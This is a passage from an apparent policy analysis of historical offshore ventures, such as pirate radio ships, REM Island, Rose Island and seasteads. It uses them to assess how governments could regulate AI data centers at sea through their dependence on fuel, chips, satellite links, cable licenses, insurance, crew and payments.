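Offshore radio lasted longest of these ventures. In the early 1960s, public broadcasters had a monopoly on radio in most of Western Europe, and many of them played little pop music and carried no advertising. Entrepreneurs put transmitters on ships just outside the territorial sea, which was then three nautical miles wide off Britain and the Netherlands. *Broadcasting From The High Seas* (Harris, 1977) follows the stations from Denmark and Sweden to Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium. Many of the ships had foreign flags, but the British stations kept their sales and management offices in Britain, according to WordDisk's *Marine Broadcasting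 Offences Act*.

### The Dutch raid on REM Island

REM Island was a platform on steel legs about 10 kilometers off Noordwijk, on the Dutch coast, and had no flag. Its owners wanted to broadcast commercial television and radio, which the Netherlands did not allow on land. The Dutch press was already debating whether the project was legal as the platform neared completion, according to offshoreradio.info's *REM Island Project* (2023). Regular television programs began on 1 September 1964.

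The Dutch government had a weak legal basis for closing the REM Island station. As Soons notes, a coastal state's rights over its continental shelf were then limited to exploring it and exploiting its resources, and the station extracted nothing. The best argument for Dutch authority was that some state had to govern the platform and the Netherlands was most affected.

In December 1964 the Dutch parliament passed a law extending Dutch criminal law to structures on the country's continental shelf. The owners announced that they had sold the television business to a British company, but that did not protect the platform. Television broadcasts stopped on 14 December. The staff had orders not to resist when Dutch police boarded three days later, with help from the navy, and shut down the radio station.

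The raid came less than four months after the first regular program. Today the Netherlands would not need a special legal theory to act, because its territorial sea now extends 12 nautical miles and includes the site. Farther out, article 60 of UNCLOS would cover a commercial platform like this one.

### Punishing the people who helped from land

The radio ships were a harder problem, because a foreign-registered ship on the high seas was under its flag state's exclusive jurisdiction. European governments therefore went after the people on land who kept the ships running. The Council of Europe's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts* (1965) required each party to punish anyone who set up or operated a station on a ship or aircraft outside national territory. Parties also had to punish anyone who knowingly helped one by:

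- providing, maintaining or repairing equipment;
- providing supplies;
- carrying people, equipment or supplies;
- ordering or producing material for broadcast, including advertisements;
- providing advertising services for the station.

The agreement applied to a party's nationals at home and on ships outside national territory. It also applied to foreigners who helped a station from the party's territory or ships. A British grocer who delivered food to a station on a Panamanian ship could therefore face prosecution in Britain, and so could a Danish advertising agent working in London. Help for people in distress was exempt.

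The agreement relied on powers that states already had over their own territory and nationals, and gave them no new power to board foreign ships. Each party could also apply the same rules to platforms on the seabed. The agreement came into force on 19 October 1967 for its first parties, including Belgium and Denmark, and France and West Germany joined within three years, according to the entry *European Agreement for the prevention of broadcasts* in the Dutch government's treaty database.

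Britain passed its own law against offshore broadcasting before it joined the European agreement. Harris describes the catalyst as the fatal shooting of the owner of Radio City, a station on an old fort in the Thames Estuary. The Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act, which took effect on 15 August 1967, made it a crime for British subjects to work on the stations and for anyone in Britain to supply them or buy advertising on them. The maximum penalty was two years in prison. Britain then ratified the European agreement, which bound it from 3 December, according to the UK Foreign Office's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts* (1968).

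Most of the British stations closed by the day the act took effect. Radio Caroline kept its two ships broadcasting with supplies from the Netherlands, which had not yet joined the agreement. But it had lost most of its British advertisers, and in March 1968 the Dutch company that serviced the ships towed them away over unpaid bills. The Netherlands closed this legal gap in 1974. Harris links that decision to a feud between Radio Veronica and Radio North Sea International that ended with the bombing of the latter's ship.

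The British act was probably not the only reason the stations declined. About six weeks after it took effect, the BBC opened a pop station, Radio 1, and hired several presenters from the ships. Listeners then had less reason to tune in to an offshore station, and that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the act.

### The boarding of Radio Caroline's ship

Radio Caroline returned to the air in the 1970s. By 1989 it was broadcasting from the *Ross Revenge*, a former trawler anchored in international waters off southeast England, which also carried a Dutch-language station. On 19 August that year, armed Dutch officials boarded the ship from a tug, with a British official present. They removed or wrecked much of the broadcasting equipment and took the Dutch staff ashore.

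The station's supporters called the raid piracy. The Dutch authorities said that the ship's Panamanian registration had lapsed in 1987, so no state was entitled to protect it, and that its broadcasts broke international radio regulations. UNCLOS was not yet in force, and the 1958 High Seas Convention listed neither broadcasting nor a lack of nationality as a ground for boarding, so the Dutch needed the broader theory that any state may act against a stateless ship.

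Radio Caroline was back on the air within weeks of the raid, at lower power. The Broadcasting Act 1990 then gave British officers their own power to board such ships. The station stopped broadcasting from international waters that November, and a year later the *Ross Revenge* ran aground on the Goodwin Sands, off Kent.

### Article 109: an exception written for radio

By then governments had agreed on a clearer rule. Article 109 of UNCLOS requires all states to cooperate in suppressing unauthorized broadcasting from the high seas, and it lets five kinds of state prosecute the people responsible:

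- the flag state of the ship;
- the state of registry, if the station is on an installation;
- the state of which the person is a national;
- any state where people can receive the transmissions;
- any state whose authorized radio communications suffer interference.

Any of these states may also arrest the people and the ship on the high seas and seize the transmitter. For example, if a pop station on a Panamanian ship could be heard in Lisbon, Portugal could board the ship without Panama's consent, bring a Brazilian announcer ashore and put him on trial.

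Portugal could not do the same to a computing ship that served customers in Lisbon. Article 109 defines unauthorized broadcasting as transmitting "sound radio or television broadcasts" intended for the general public, contrary to international regulations. A data center sends files, model outputs and other data to particular customers. Article 109 would cover a ship that used an AI model to make radio programs and broadcast them, but only because of the broadcasts.

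A court would have little room to extend article 109's definition of unauthorized broadcasting, because the article is an express exception to the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction. States that wanted a similar power over computing would have to negotiate one.

Radio was also an easier subject for such a rule. Anyone with a receiver can show that a broadcast reaches Portugal, but the effects of a model trained at sea may be disputed or may appear years later. Even so, governments did not adopt the radio rule in UNCLOS until 1982, 24 years after Denmark's first offshore station began broadcasting. The treaty came into force in 1994, after most of the stations had gone.

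### Rose Island

Other ventures claimed to be outside every state's authority. Giorgio Rosa, an engineer from Bologna, spent about ten years developing a platform in the Adriatic off Rimini. Blitz Quotidiano reports that it covered 400 square meters and stood 11 kilometers from the coast, which put it just outside Italy's territorial sea at the time. In 1968 Rosa declared it an independent republic with its own currency and official language.

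In 1966, before Rosa declared independence, the harbor office in Rimini ordered him to stop work because Italy had granted the same area to the energy company Eni, according to Mareonline's *Repubblica delle Rose, lo Stato nato su un'isola d'acciaio a Riccione*. Eni later installed gas wells there. The concession gave Italy a better argument than the Netherlands had against REM Island, because Rosa's platform stood in an area where Italy was using its resource rights. Several lawyers still maintained that the platform broke no law.

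Italian police took over the platform after 55 days of independence. The authorities ordered its demolition, and navy divers blew it up in February 1969.

Rosa challenged the demolition order in the Italian courts. One issue in *Chierici and Rosa v. Ministry of the Merchant Navy* (1969) was whether the 1958 treaties gave private individuals an enforceable right to use the high seas. Rosa would have needed a state's authority under Soons's view of private builders, and he had none. The court ruled in November 1969, nine months after the explosions, so a victory could not have saved the platform.

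### *United States v. Ray*

The United States used an injunction, rather than explosives as Italy had, against two rival groups that wanted to build countries on Triumph Reef and Long Reef. The reefs lie about four and a half miles off Florida, near Miami, and in the 1960s they were outside the US territorial sea. Louis Ray, a Louisiana resident, planned the Grand Capri Republic, and Atlantis Development Corporation, a Bahamian company, planned Atlantis, Isle of Gold.

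Avoiding regulation was part of the business plan for Atlantis. The trial judge's ruling, Fulton's *Memorandum Opinion*, quotes testimony about a possible casino and a bank with numbered accounts like those in Switzerland. The promoters budgeted $1 million of a total $250 million for a government palace and congress. They wanted payment in what a witness called "good old hard American money," not in their new country's currency.

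Both groups knew that the government wanted them to have a permit:

1. In September 1963 Atlantis began placing buildings on the reefs, and a hurricane washed three of them out to sea.
2. The Army Corps of Engineers told the company in October that it needed a permit. The company disputed this and never applied for one.
3. Ray's contractor applied for a permit in November 1964, and the Corps refused it.
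4. In March 1965 Ray and the contractor began dredging and filling anyway.
5. The government sued on 9 April and won a preliminary injunction 12 days later.

The claimants argued that the reefs were islands and that they had discovered them. Fulton rejected this because the reefs are under water at high tide, which made them part of the seabed. He permanently banned the construction because nobody had a permit, but he refused to treat it as trespass because the United States did not own the reefs.

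The appeals court upheld Fulton's permanent ban and also granted the government an injunction on a second ground. Judge Ainsworth (1970), in *United States of America v. Louis M. Ray*, held that the government did not have to own the reefs to get an injunction, because it had exclusive rights over the shelf's natural resources. These included the coral, which the dredging was killing. He added that the country obviously had an interest in preventing a new sovereign nation so close to Florida.

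The ruling would help the US government against a seabed module that damaged a reef. It is less useful against a module on bare mud, because Ainsworth expressly left open the case of a structure that did not interfere with American resource rights. The government had asked for a narrow ruling, arguing in its brief that claiming more rights over the shelf than the case required would be against American interests, presumably because other coastal states could then claim as much.

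### The Thai navy and the floating home

The seasteading movement's first inhabited home in open water was a cabin on a floating spar off Phuket, Thailand, in early 2019. It was 14 nautical miles from the coast, two miles outside Thailand's territorial sea. The company Ocean Builders paid for it. Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin investor, lived there with his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, for about two months.

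Navy officers inspected the cabin on 13 April and found nobody on board. Two days later the navy filed a criminal complaint under a law against acts that harm Thailand's independence or bring part of the country under foreign sovereignty, according to The Phuket News. The maximum penalty was death. On 22 April about 300 naval personnel and three vessels arrived to dismantle the cabin and tow it to port, according to The Maritime Executive's *Thai Navy Tows Away "Seasteading" Platform* (2019). The couple had already fled. They said they had only lived in the cabin and had not built it (The Phuket News, 2019).

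The navy justified removing the cabin by calling it a hazard to navigation and a threat to sovereignty, and by noting that the site was in Thailand's EEZ, according to The Nation's *Seastead dismantled and being towed to port*.

The navy's best argument was that the cabin was in Thailand's exclusive economic zone (EEZ). Ocean Builders was testing a product it hoped to sell, so Thailand could call the cabin an installation with an economic purpose and require permission for it under article 60. The sovereignty charge was much weaker, because a state has no sovereignty over its EEZ. No court tested either argument. The cabin had no flag, so no flag state could complain about its removal.

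### The cruise ship *Satoshi*

Ocean Builders moved to Panama and tried again, this time with the government's support. In October 2020 it bought the *Pacific Dawn*, a 245-meter cruise ship, for a reported $9.5 million. It renamed the ship *Satoshi*, after the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin, and put it under the Panamanian flag. The company planned to anchor it permanently in the Gulf of Panama as a home for people who worked and traded in cryptocurrency. Residents would pay no tax on income from businesses outside Panama, according to Elmhirst's *Cruise control*.

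The owners of the *Satoshi* asked Panama's maritime authority to class it as a non-seagoing vessel, which they estimated would have freed them from about 32 of the 35 maritime treaties that Panama had accepted. The authority refused because the ship had an engine and a flag, according to the company's statement in Cruise Industry News' *Crypto Cruise Ship Project Dead; Ship Sold for Scrap* (2020).

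The *Satoshi* was expensive to run, even though it was supposed to stay in one place. Panama would not let it discharge even treated wastewater in its waters, so the ship would have had to sail 12 nautical miles out about every 20 days to empty its tanks. It also needed a full-time crew. Elmhirst reports that a ship like this can cost up to $1 million a month to run, even in port.

Insurance was the obstacle the owners could not overcome. Owners of most large ships buy liability cover from *P&I clubs* (protection and indemnity), associations of shipowners who insure one another against claims for injuries, pollution and wreck removal. The company had insurance to sail the *Satoshi*, but no club would insure it as a stationary community. The closest the company came to an offer was a $1 million premium for at most $5 million of cover, far less than the law required.

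Without that insurance, the ship could not have a crew, and without a crew it would lose its classification and its flag, as the chief executive explained in The Maritime Executive's *Satoshi Floating Community on Former Cruise Ship Sold for Scrap* (2020). The company gave up in December, while the ship was still crossing the Atlantic.

The insurers never told the company why they refused. The ship's captain guessed that they distrusted a bitcoin business and feared lawsuits from American residents. He also said that one of the owners had admitted the cabins weren't selling, so the project might have failed even with insurance.

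The owners announced the ship's sale to an Indian scrapyard, but the deal collapsed. Elmhirst reports that the company blamed the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, while TradeWinds cites sources who said that creditors had the ship arrested in Colón over payment disputes. A cruise company then bought it for about $12 million and it went back to carrying tourists, so the insurers had evidently objected to the plan rather than the ship.

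### What ended each venture

| Venture | Legal position | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| REM Island | Platform without a flag | A new law, then a police raid |
| British radio ships, 1967–68 | Ships, many with foreign flags | A new law that cut off advertisers, staff and supplies |
| Radio Caroline's *Ross Revenge* | Ship whose registration was disputed | Not the 1989 raid; the station broadcast for another year |
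| Rose Island | Platform without a flag | Police seizure and explosives |
| Florida reefs | Unlicensed structures on the US shelf | A court order under existing law |
| Phuket seastead | Floating home without a flag | Removal by the navy |
| *Satoshi* | Panamanian ship | No insurance, and few customers |

States used force mainly against structures that had no flag. They pressured flagged ships from land, or left it to insurers to constrain them. The raid on the *Ross Revenge* fits this pattern, because the Dutch authorities said the ship no longer had a flag. A valid registration would therefore be useful to a company planning a data center, though it would not stop suppliers and insurers from withdrawing.

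All four of the platforms and floating structures were also close to shore. The farthest, the Phuket cabin, was about 26 kilometers out, and the other three sites would be inside the territorial sea today, so none of these cases shows what a government would do about a platform in the middle of the Atlantic.

Radio stations were unusually exposed to pressure from land because their audience and most of their advertisers were in the countries that wanted to close them. A computing ship could sell to customers on another continent. The 1965 agreement would still be a useful model if the main customer countries joined it, but the Dutch supply line to Radio Caroline shows how much one country's absence can weaken such an agreement.

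These cases are too few and too unrepresentative to support a general rule. People remember them because they involved a navy, a bomb or a financial failure that made the news, whereas a business that operated quietly offshore would have left less of a record. Some ventures also lasted. Radio Caroline broadcast from the sea for 26 years, with long interruptions, and nobody has removed Sealand, where a company ran servers in the 2000s. Several of the founders invited a confrontation by declaring a new country, which a company that only wanted lenient rules would have no reason to do. A large data center company would also have more money than Rosa or Ocean Builders, and perhaps the support of a government that wanted its computing power.

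## What does a data center at sea still need from land?

The cruise ship *Satoshi* had a flag and working engines, but its owners could not open it as a floating community without insurance. A data center at sea would depend on more suppliers than a cruise ship does, including chip makers, satellite operators and the few technicians who can keep a large AI cluster running. A government with no authority over the ship or platform may still have authority over these companies and people.

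### Power for 100,000 chips

How much a data center needs from land depends on its size. Teague and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which could train a leading AI model. The chips alone draw about 70 MW, and other server hardware and network switches bring the total to about 150 MW. A cluster of newer, denser chips might need 200 MW.

Supplying 150 megawatts would take 750 of Panthalassa's planned 200-kilowatt Ocean-4 nodes, or 5,000 of the 30-kilowatt Ocean-3. In practice it would take more, because waves vary and no node would run at full output all the time. Each H100 GPU needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, so one Ocean-4 could run about 130 of them.

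A computing ship could burn fuel instead. A large marine engine uses roughly 0.2 kilograms of fuel per kilowatt-hour. A 150 MW cluster uses 3.6 million kilowatt-hours a day, so its engines would burn about 720 metric tons of fuel a day, or 263,000 a year. A tanker carrying 10,000 tons would have to come every two weeks.

At an assumed $600 a ton, fuel would cost 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $430,000 a day, which an operator with valuable work might be willing to pay. Fuel deliveries are more vulnerable to government action. A state can forbid its fuel companies to supply the ship, and it can put the supply tankers on a sanctions list, as the EU did with ships that refuelled Russia's shadow fleet.

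If a moored barge or a seabed module takes its power from shore, the local grid company can disconnect it. Wave power avoids this problem but requires spreading the chips over hundreds of hulls.

### Chips and repairs

The United States can use export controls to keep an offshore operator from getting advanced chips and, later, spare parts for them. Spare parts matter because large clusters break down often. The most detailed public record comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, an AI model released in 2024. Teague and colleagues recount that the training run, which used 16,384 H100 chips, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

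At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 47 interruptions a day, or one every half hour. This is a rough estimate because the figure is from 2024, and newer chips and software may behave differently. Software can restart a run after many faults without a technician, but other faults need someone to unplug a connector and plug it back in, or to clean dust off an optical fiber.

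A crewed computing ship or a moored barge could keep technicians and spare parts on board, much like a data center on land, but a seabed module could not. Teague and colleagues conclude that training a leading model under water is possible but harder than training it on land, and hands-on maintenance is the most serious obstacle they identify.

The low failure rate of Microsoft's Natick capsule may not apply to AI training at sea. Fewer than 1% of its servers failed in two years on the seabed, about an eighth of the rate on land, perhaps because the capsule was full of dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to bump into things. But it contained no GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, and its servers did not have to work together on one training run, in which a single fault can interrupt the whole cluster. If a Natick server failed, the others took over its work.

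The chips in a sealed module also go out of date. New generations of AI chips appear every 12 to 18 months, while operators design sealed modules to stay underwater for three to five years.

Modules and cable-connected barges also depend on specialized ships. The world has about 60 cable-laying vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle power cables. The main operators include companies in the United States, Europe, Japan and China, whose governments could forbid them to install or repair a particular cable.

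### Data links for training and inference

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, so they need to be close to each other. Within a cluster, copper cables between racks reach about 3 meters, and the first layer of optical connections reaches about 50 meters. These short distances suit one large hull much better than a fleet of small ones.

Training a model the size of the largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, on hundreds of drifting nodes would require each node to exchange updates many thousands of times. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of updates is 810 gigabytes. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has listed a maritime plan with 2 terabytes (TB) of data a month for $3,545, which is enough for one node to make only two exchanges.

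A large customer could negotiate a bigger contract, and researchers have found ways to compress the updates and share them less often. Even so, splitting one training run among hundreds of nodes linked by satellite would be much harder than running it in one place.

*Inference*, the use of a trained model to answer requests, suits drifting nodes better. The 130 or so chips on an Ocean-4 could run a large model by themselves and send back only the answers. If each chip generated 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at about four bytes each, the node would send about 1.3 TB of text a month. That fits within Starlink's 2 TB plan if the incoming requests are short. Images and video would need far more data.

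If the node used up its allowance, Starlink could, under its terms, reduce the node's upload speed to 0.5 megabits per second, which is enough to carry about an eighth of the node's text.

A node that serves customers would therefore stop earning money as soon as it lost its link to shore. But a computing ship with the whole cluster on board could load its training data in port, continue the training run with a poor connection, and bring the finished model home on a disk. To stop such a ship, governments would have to rely more on its need for fuel and repairs.

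### Cable landing licenses

UNCLOS lets all states lay cables across the high seas and the continental shelf, but article 79 preserves a coastal state's right to set conditions for cables that enter its territory or territorial sea. A data center with a cable to shore therefore needs the cooperation of the state where the cable lands, even if the data center is outside that state's jurisdiction.

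In the United States, the Cable Landing License Act of 1921 requires a license to land or operate certain submarine cables. The FCC, the US communications regulator, set out in August 2025 which cables need one:

- cables between the United States and a foreign country;
- cables that connect Alaska, Hawaii or a US territory with the continental United States or with one another;
- cables between two points in the same part of the country, if any of the route is more than 12 nautical miles from the coast.

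A cable from Oregon to a data center on the high seas is not on this list, because its far end is in neither the United States nor a foreign country. But the act covers cables that connect the United States "directly or indirectly" with a foreign country, so the operator would probably need a license if a second cable ran from the data center to Japan.

If the data center had only one cable, the FCC would have to stretch the act's wording to cover it. The FCC already reads "one portion of the United States" broadly to mean any part of the country. But for this purpose it treats the country as ending 12 nautical miles from the coast, so a data center farther out is hard to describe as a portion of the United States. The operator would still need other permits to bring the cable ashore, including one from the Army Corps of Engineers.

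Where the act does apply, it gives the government a lot of control. The FCC presumes it should refuse an applicant controlled by a "foreign adversary", such as China, unless the applicant shows otherwise. It applies the same presumption to cables that would land in such a country. It can also revoke a license with the State Department's approval, and it has declined to limit its reasons for doing so to a fixed list.

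In June 2026 the FCC adopted a licensing requirement for companies that own or operate terminal equipment, which sends and receives signals at the end of a submarine cable, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures*. A company that leases capacity on someone else's cable may now need a license too if it owns or operates this equipment.

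### Who can switch off a satellite link?

A drifting node or a computing ship in mid-ocean will usually depend on satellites, and several governments help decide whether it can use them.

A computing ship needs a license from its flag state to operate a radio transmitter. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates the use of radio frequencies. Under article 18 of its *Radio Regulations* (2020), a private company may not operate a transmitter without a license from the government responsible for it. For a ship registered in Panama, that is the Panamanian government.

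The license concerns frequencies and interference, so Panama would not ordinarily look at what the ship was computing before issuing it. But Panama could cancel the license if the owner ignored its orders, and then ask the satellite company to end the service. This would be a useful sanction for a flag state without an ocean-going navy. A platform with no flag might not find any government willing to license its transmitter.

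The state that registers a satellite network with the ITU has more direct control. ITU's *Resolution 123 (WRC-23)* (2023) sets rules for terminals on ships and aircraft that communicate with satellites in low and other moving orbits. It covers certain frequency bands and gives the state that registered the network these duties:

- make sure that a control center permanently monitors and controls the terminals;
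- make sure that no terminal transmits from the territory or territorial waters of a state that has not authorized it;
- eliminate any unacceptable interference that the terminals cause.

The state responsible for the ship has much less to do. If another government complains of interference, the ship's state must provide a contact who can help identify the state behind the satellite network. If the interference continues for 30 days after the ITU sends a reminder, the ITU's Radio Regulations Board can take up the case and may cancel the network's right to use the frequency.

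The resolution protects other radio users and does not mention AI. But a network that permanently controls its terminals can also turn one off for other reasons, regardless of the ship's location or flag.

Satellite companies have cut off users or warned that they would. In 2023 Starlink told sailors whose plans didn't cover the ocean that they would soon be able to use their connection there only to change plans, according to Yachting World's *Starlink has shaken up its offering for cruising sailors*. Starlink later said that SpaceX had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centers in Myanmar and that SpaceX works with law enforcement agencies around the world.

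Starlink's contract allows it to terminate the service agreement and forbids customers to resell access without permission. A company that sells AI output over the link is probably not reselling access, but it would be wise to ask Starlink first. Viasat, another satellite operator, can suspend service to energy-industry customers who haven't paid within ten days of a notice (Viasat, 2026).

Coastal states can restrict the use of satellite internet close to shore. Starlink's *What are the limitations of Global Priority service plans?* limits use in territorial waters to places where SpaceX or the customer has a license. *Use of Starlink in Chinese Waters* (2026), a shipping circular, cites reports that China penalized a foreign ship for using Starlink in the port of Ningbo. Some ship managers now have their crews disconnect the equipment before entering Chinese waters. A computing ship that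 did the same would lose its connection to customers while in port, unless it had a local connection.

### Insurance

Shipowners need insurance partly because treaties require it. The Bunkers Convention of 2001 requires ships of more than 1,000 gross tons to have insurance, or another financial guarantee, against spills of their own fuel. The Nairobi Convention requires ships of 300 gross tons or more to have similar cover for the cost of removing a wreck. Both treaties apply to ships registered in a member state and to foreign ships that use its ports. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are parties to both.

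The ship that Mitsui O.S.K. Lines plans to convert is well above both limits. The Nairobi Convention would normally also cover a floating data center on location. An owner that lost this insurance would have trouble keeping its vessel's flag registration and entering most ports.

The largest P&I clubs, which provide most of this cover, operate mainly from Britain and Scandinavia, with others in Japan and the United States. Those governments could forbid the clubs from insuring a particular ship, or any ship that trained AI models without a license. English law also implies a promise in every marine policy that the insured venture is lawful. If Britain made it a crime for a British company to train an unlicensed model at sea, the company could lose its cover even without a separate ban on insuring it.

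The operator's lenders would probably want insurance for the chips as well. At an assumed $25,000 each, 100,000 chips would be worth $2.5 billion, far more than almost any merchant ship. Insurers have little experience with how salt, vibration and storms affect chips over several years, so some might refuse or charge a high premium even if no government objected.

### Classification and crew

Insurers and flag states usually expect a large ship to have a certificate from a classification society. The American society ABS is reviewing Samsung's design. The French society Bureau Veritas gave approval in principle in July 2026 to a 30 MW design by the Singapore company Seatrium, according to MarineLink's *Bureau Veritas Gives Blessing to Seatrium’s 30MW Floating Data Center* (2026). Seatrium's design is an unpowered barge moored at a jetty, with six separate 5 MW modules.

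Classification societies assess matters such as stability, cooling and fire safety. They would have no technical reason to reject a sound ship because of the AI models trained on board, but sanctions imposed by the United States or France could give them a legal reason to do so. The owner might then lose the society's certificate and, as a result, the ship's insurance.

A state can also forbid its citizens to work on a ship, as European governments did with offshore radio stations. Ordinary seafarers would be fairly easy to replace, since many countries train them, but people who can maintain a large AI cluster are much scarcer. Many work for companies in the United States or China. Even a drifting node needs staff ashore and a vessel to tow it in when something breaks.

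### Customers and payment

In December 2026 Samsung Heavy Industries said it expected an order for a floating data center on a river in Texas, possibly with two 50 MW units. Kim (2026), in *Samsung Heavy Aims for World's First Large Floating Data Center*, reports that the final order depends on an agreement between Mousterian, which would operate the site, and a tenant, probably a large American cloud company. Samsung has met OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google to learn what they would need.

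The river is inside the United States, so US law clearly applies. A project of the same size on the high seas would need a similar customer, and there are only a few. If the US government forbade American companies to rent computing from a ship, the owner might be unable to finance it. American companies also operate data centers abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* found that they run 48% of the foreign data center projects it examined, measured by investment, so the United States could regulate much computing abroad through them.

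Small customers are harder to police because there are more of them, but most pay by card. Visa and Mastercard, both American companies, could stop processing a seller's payments. Larger customers pay by bank transfer, and dollar payments usually pass through a US bank. An operator could accept cryptocurrency or another country's currency, though many businesses would be reluctant to pay that way.

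A company that trains a model for its own use has no customers to lose while the ship is at sea. It needs enough money at the start and a market for the model afterward.

### Where a friendly government could help

Governments can use these forms of leverage without any authority over the ship itself, except for the ship's radio license, which the flag state issues. A government has less leverage when another is willing to supply what it withholds.

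| Dependency | What a friendly government could provide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and spare parts | Domestic chips or a stockpile | Few countries can make advanced AI chips |
| Power | Fuel deliveries, or a berth with grid power | A large cluster needs frequent deliveries; a berth puts it under local law |
| Data link | A cable landing or a national satellite network | Long cables are expensive, and few countries have large satellite networks |
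| Repair | A shipyard and technicians | Few technicians have worked on very large clusters |
| Insurance | A state guarantee or a national insurer | Other countries' ports may not accept it |
| Classification | A national classification society | Foreign insurers may not trust its certificates |
| Crew | Its own citizens | Specialists are scarce |
| Customers and payment | Government contracts paid in its own currency | The operator may lose its foreign customers |

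Fuel is probably the easiest of these to replace, because many countries sell it and a tanker can deliver it at sea. Insurance is harder to replace, but it is possible, since some tankers in the shadow fleet sail with Russian insurance. The EU now proposes to treat such insurance as grounds for a ban.

Advanced chips and satellite networks are the hardest needs to meet. China makes its own AI chips, is building its own satellite networks, and has shipyards, insurers and a classification society. It could therefore support a large computing ship without American help, though perhaps with less efficient chips. Panama and Liberia could register such a ship within days, but they could not supply its chips, run its satellites or rent 150 MW of computing.
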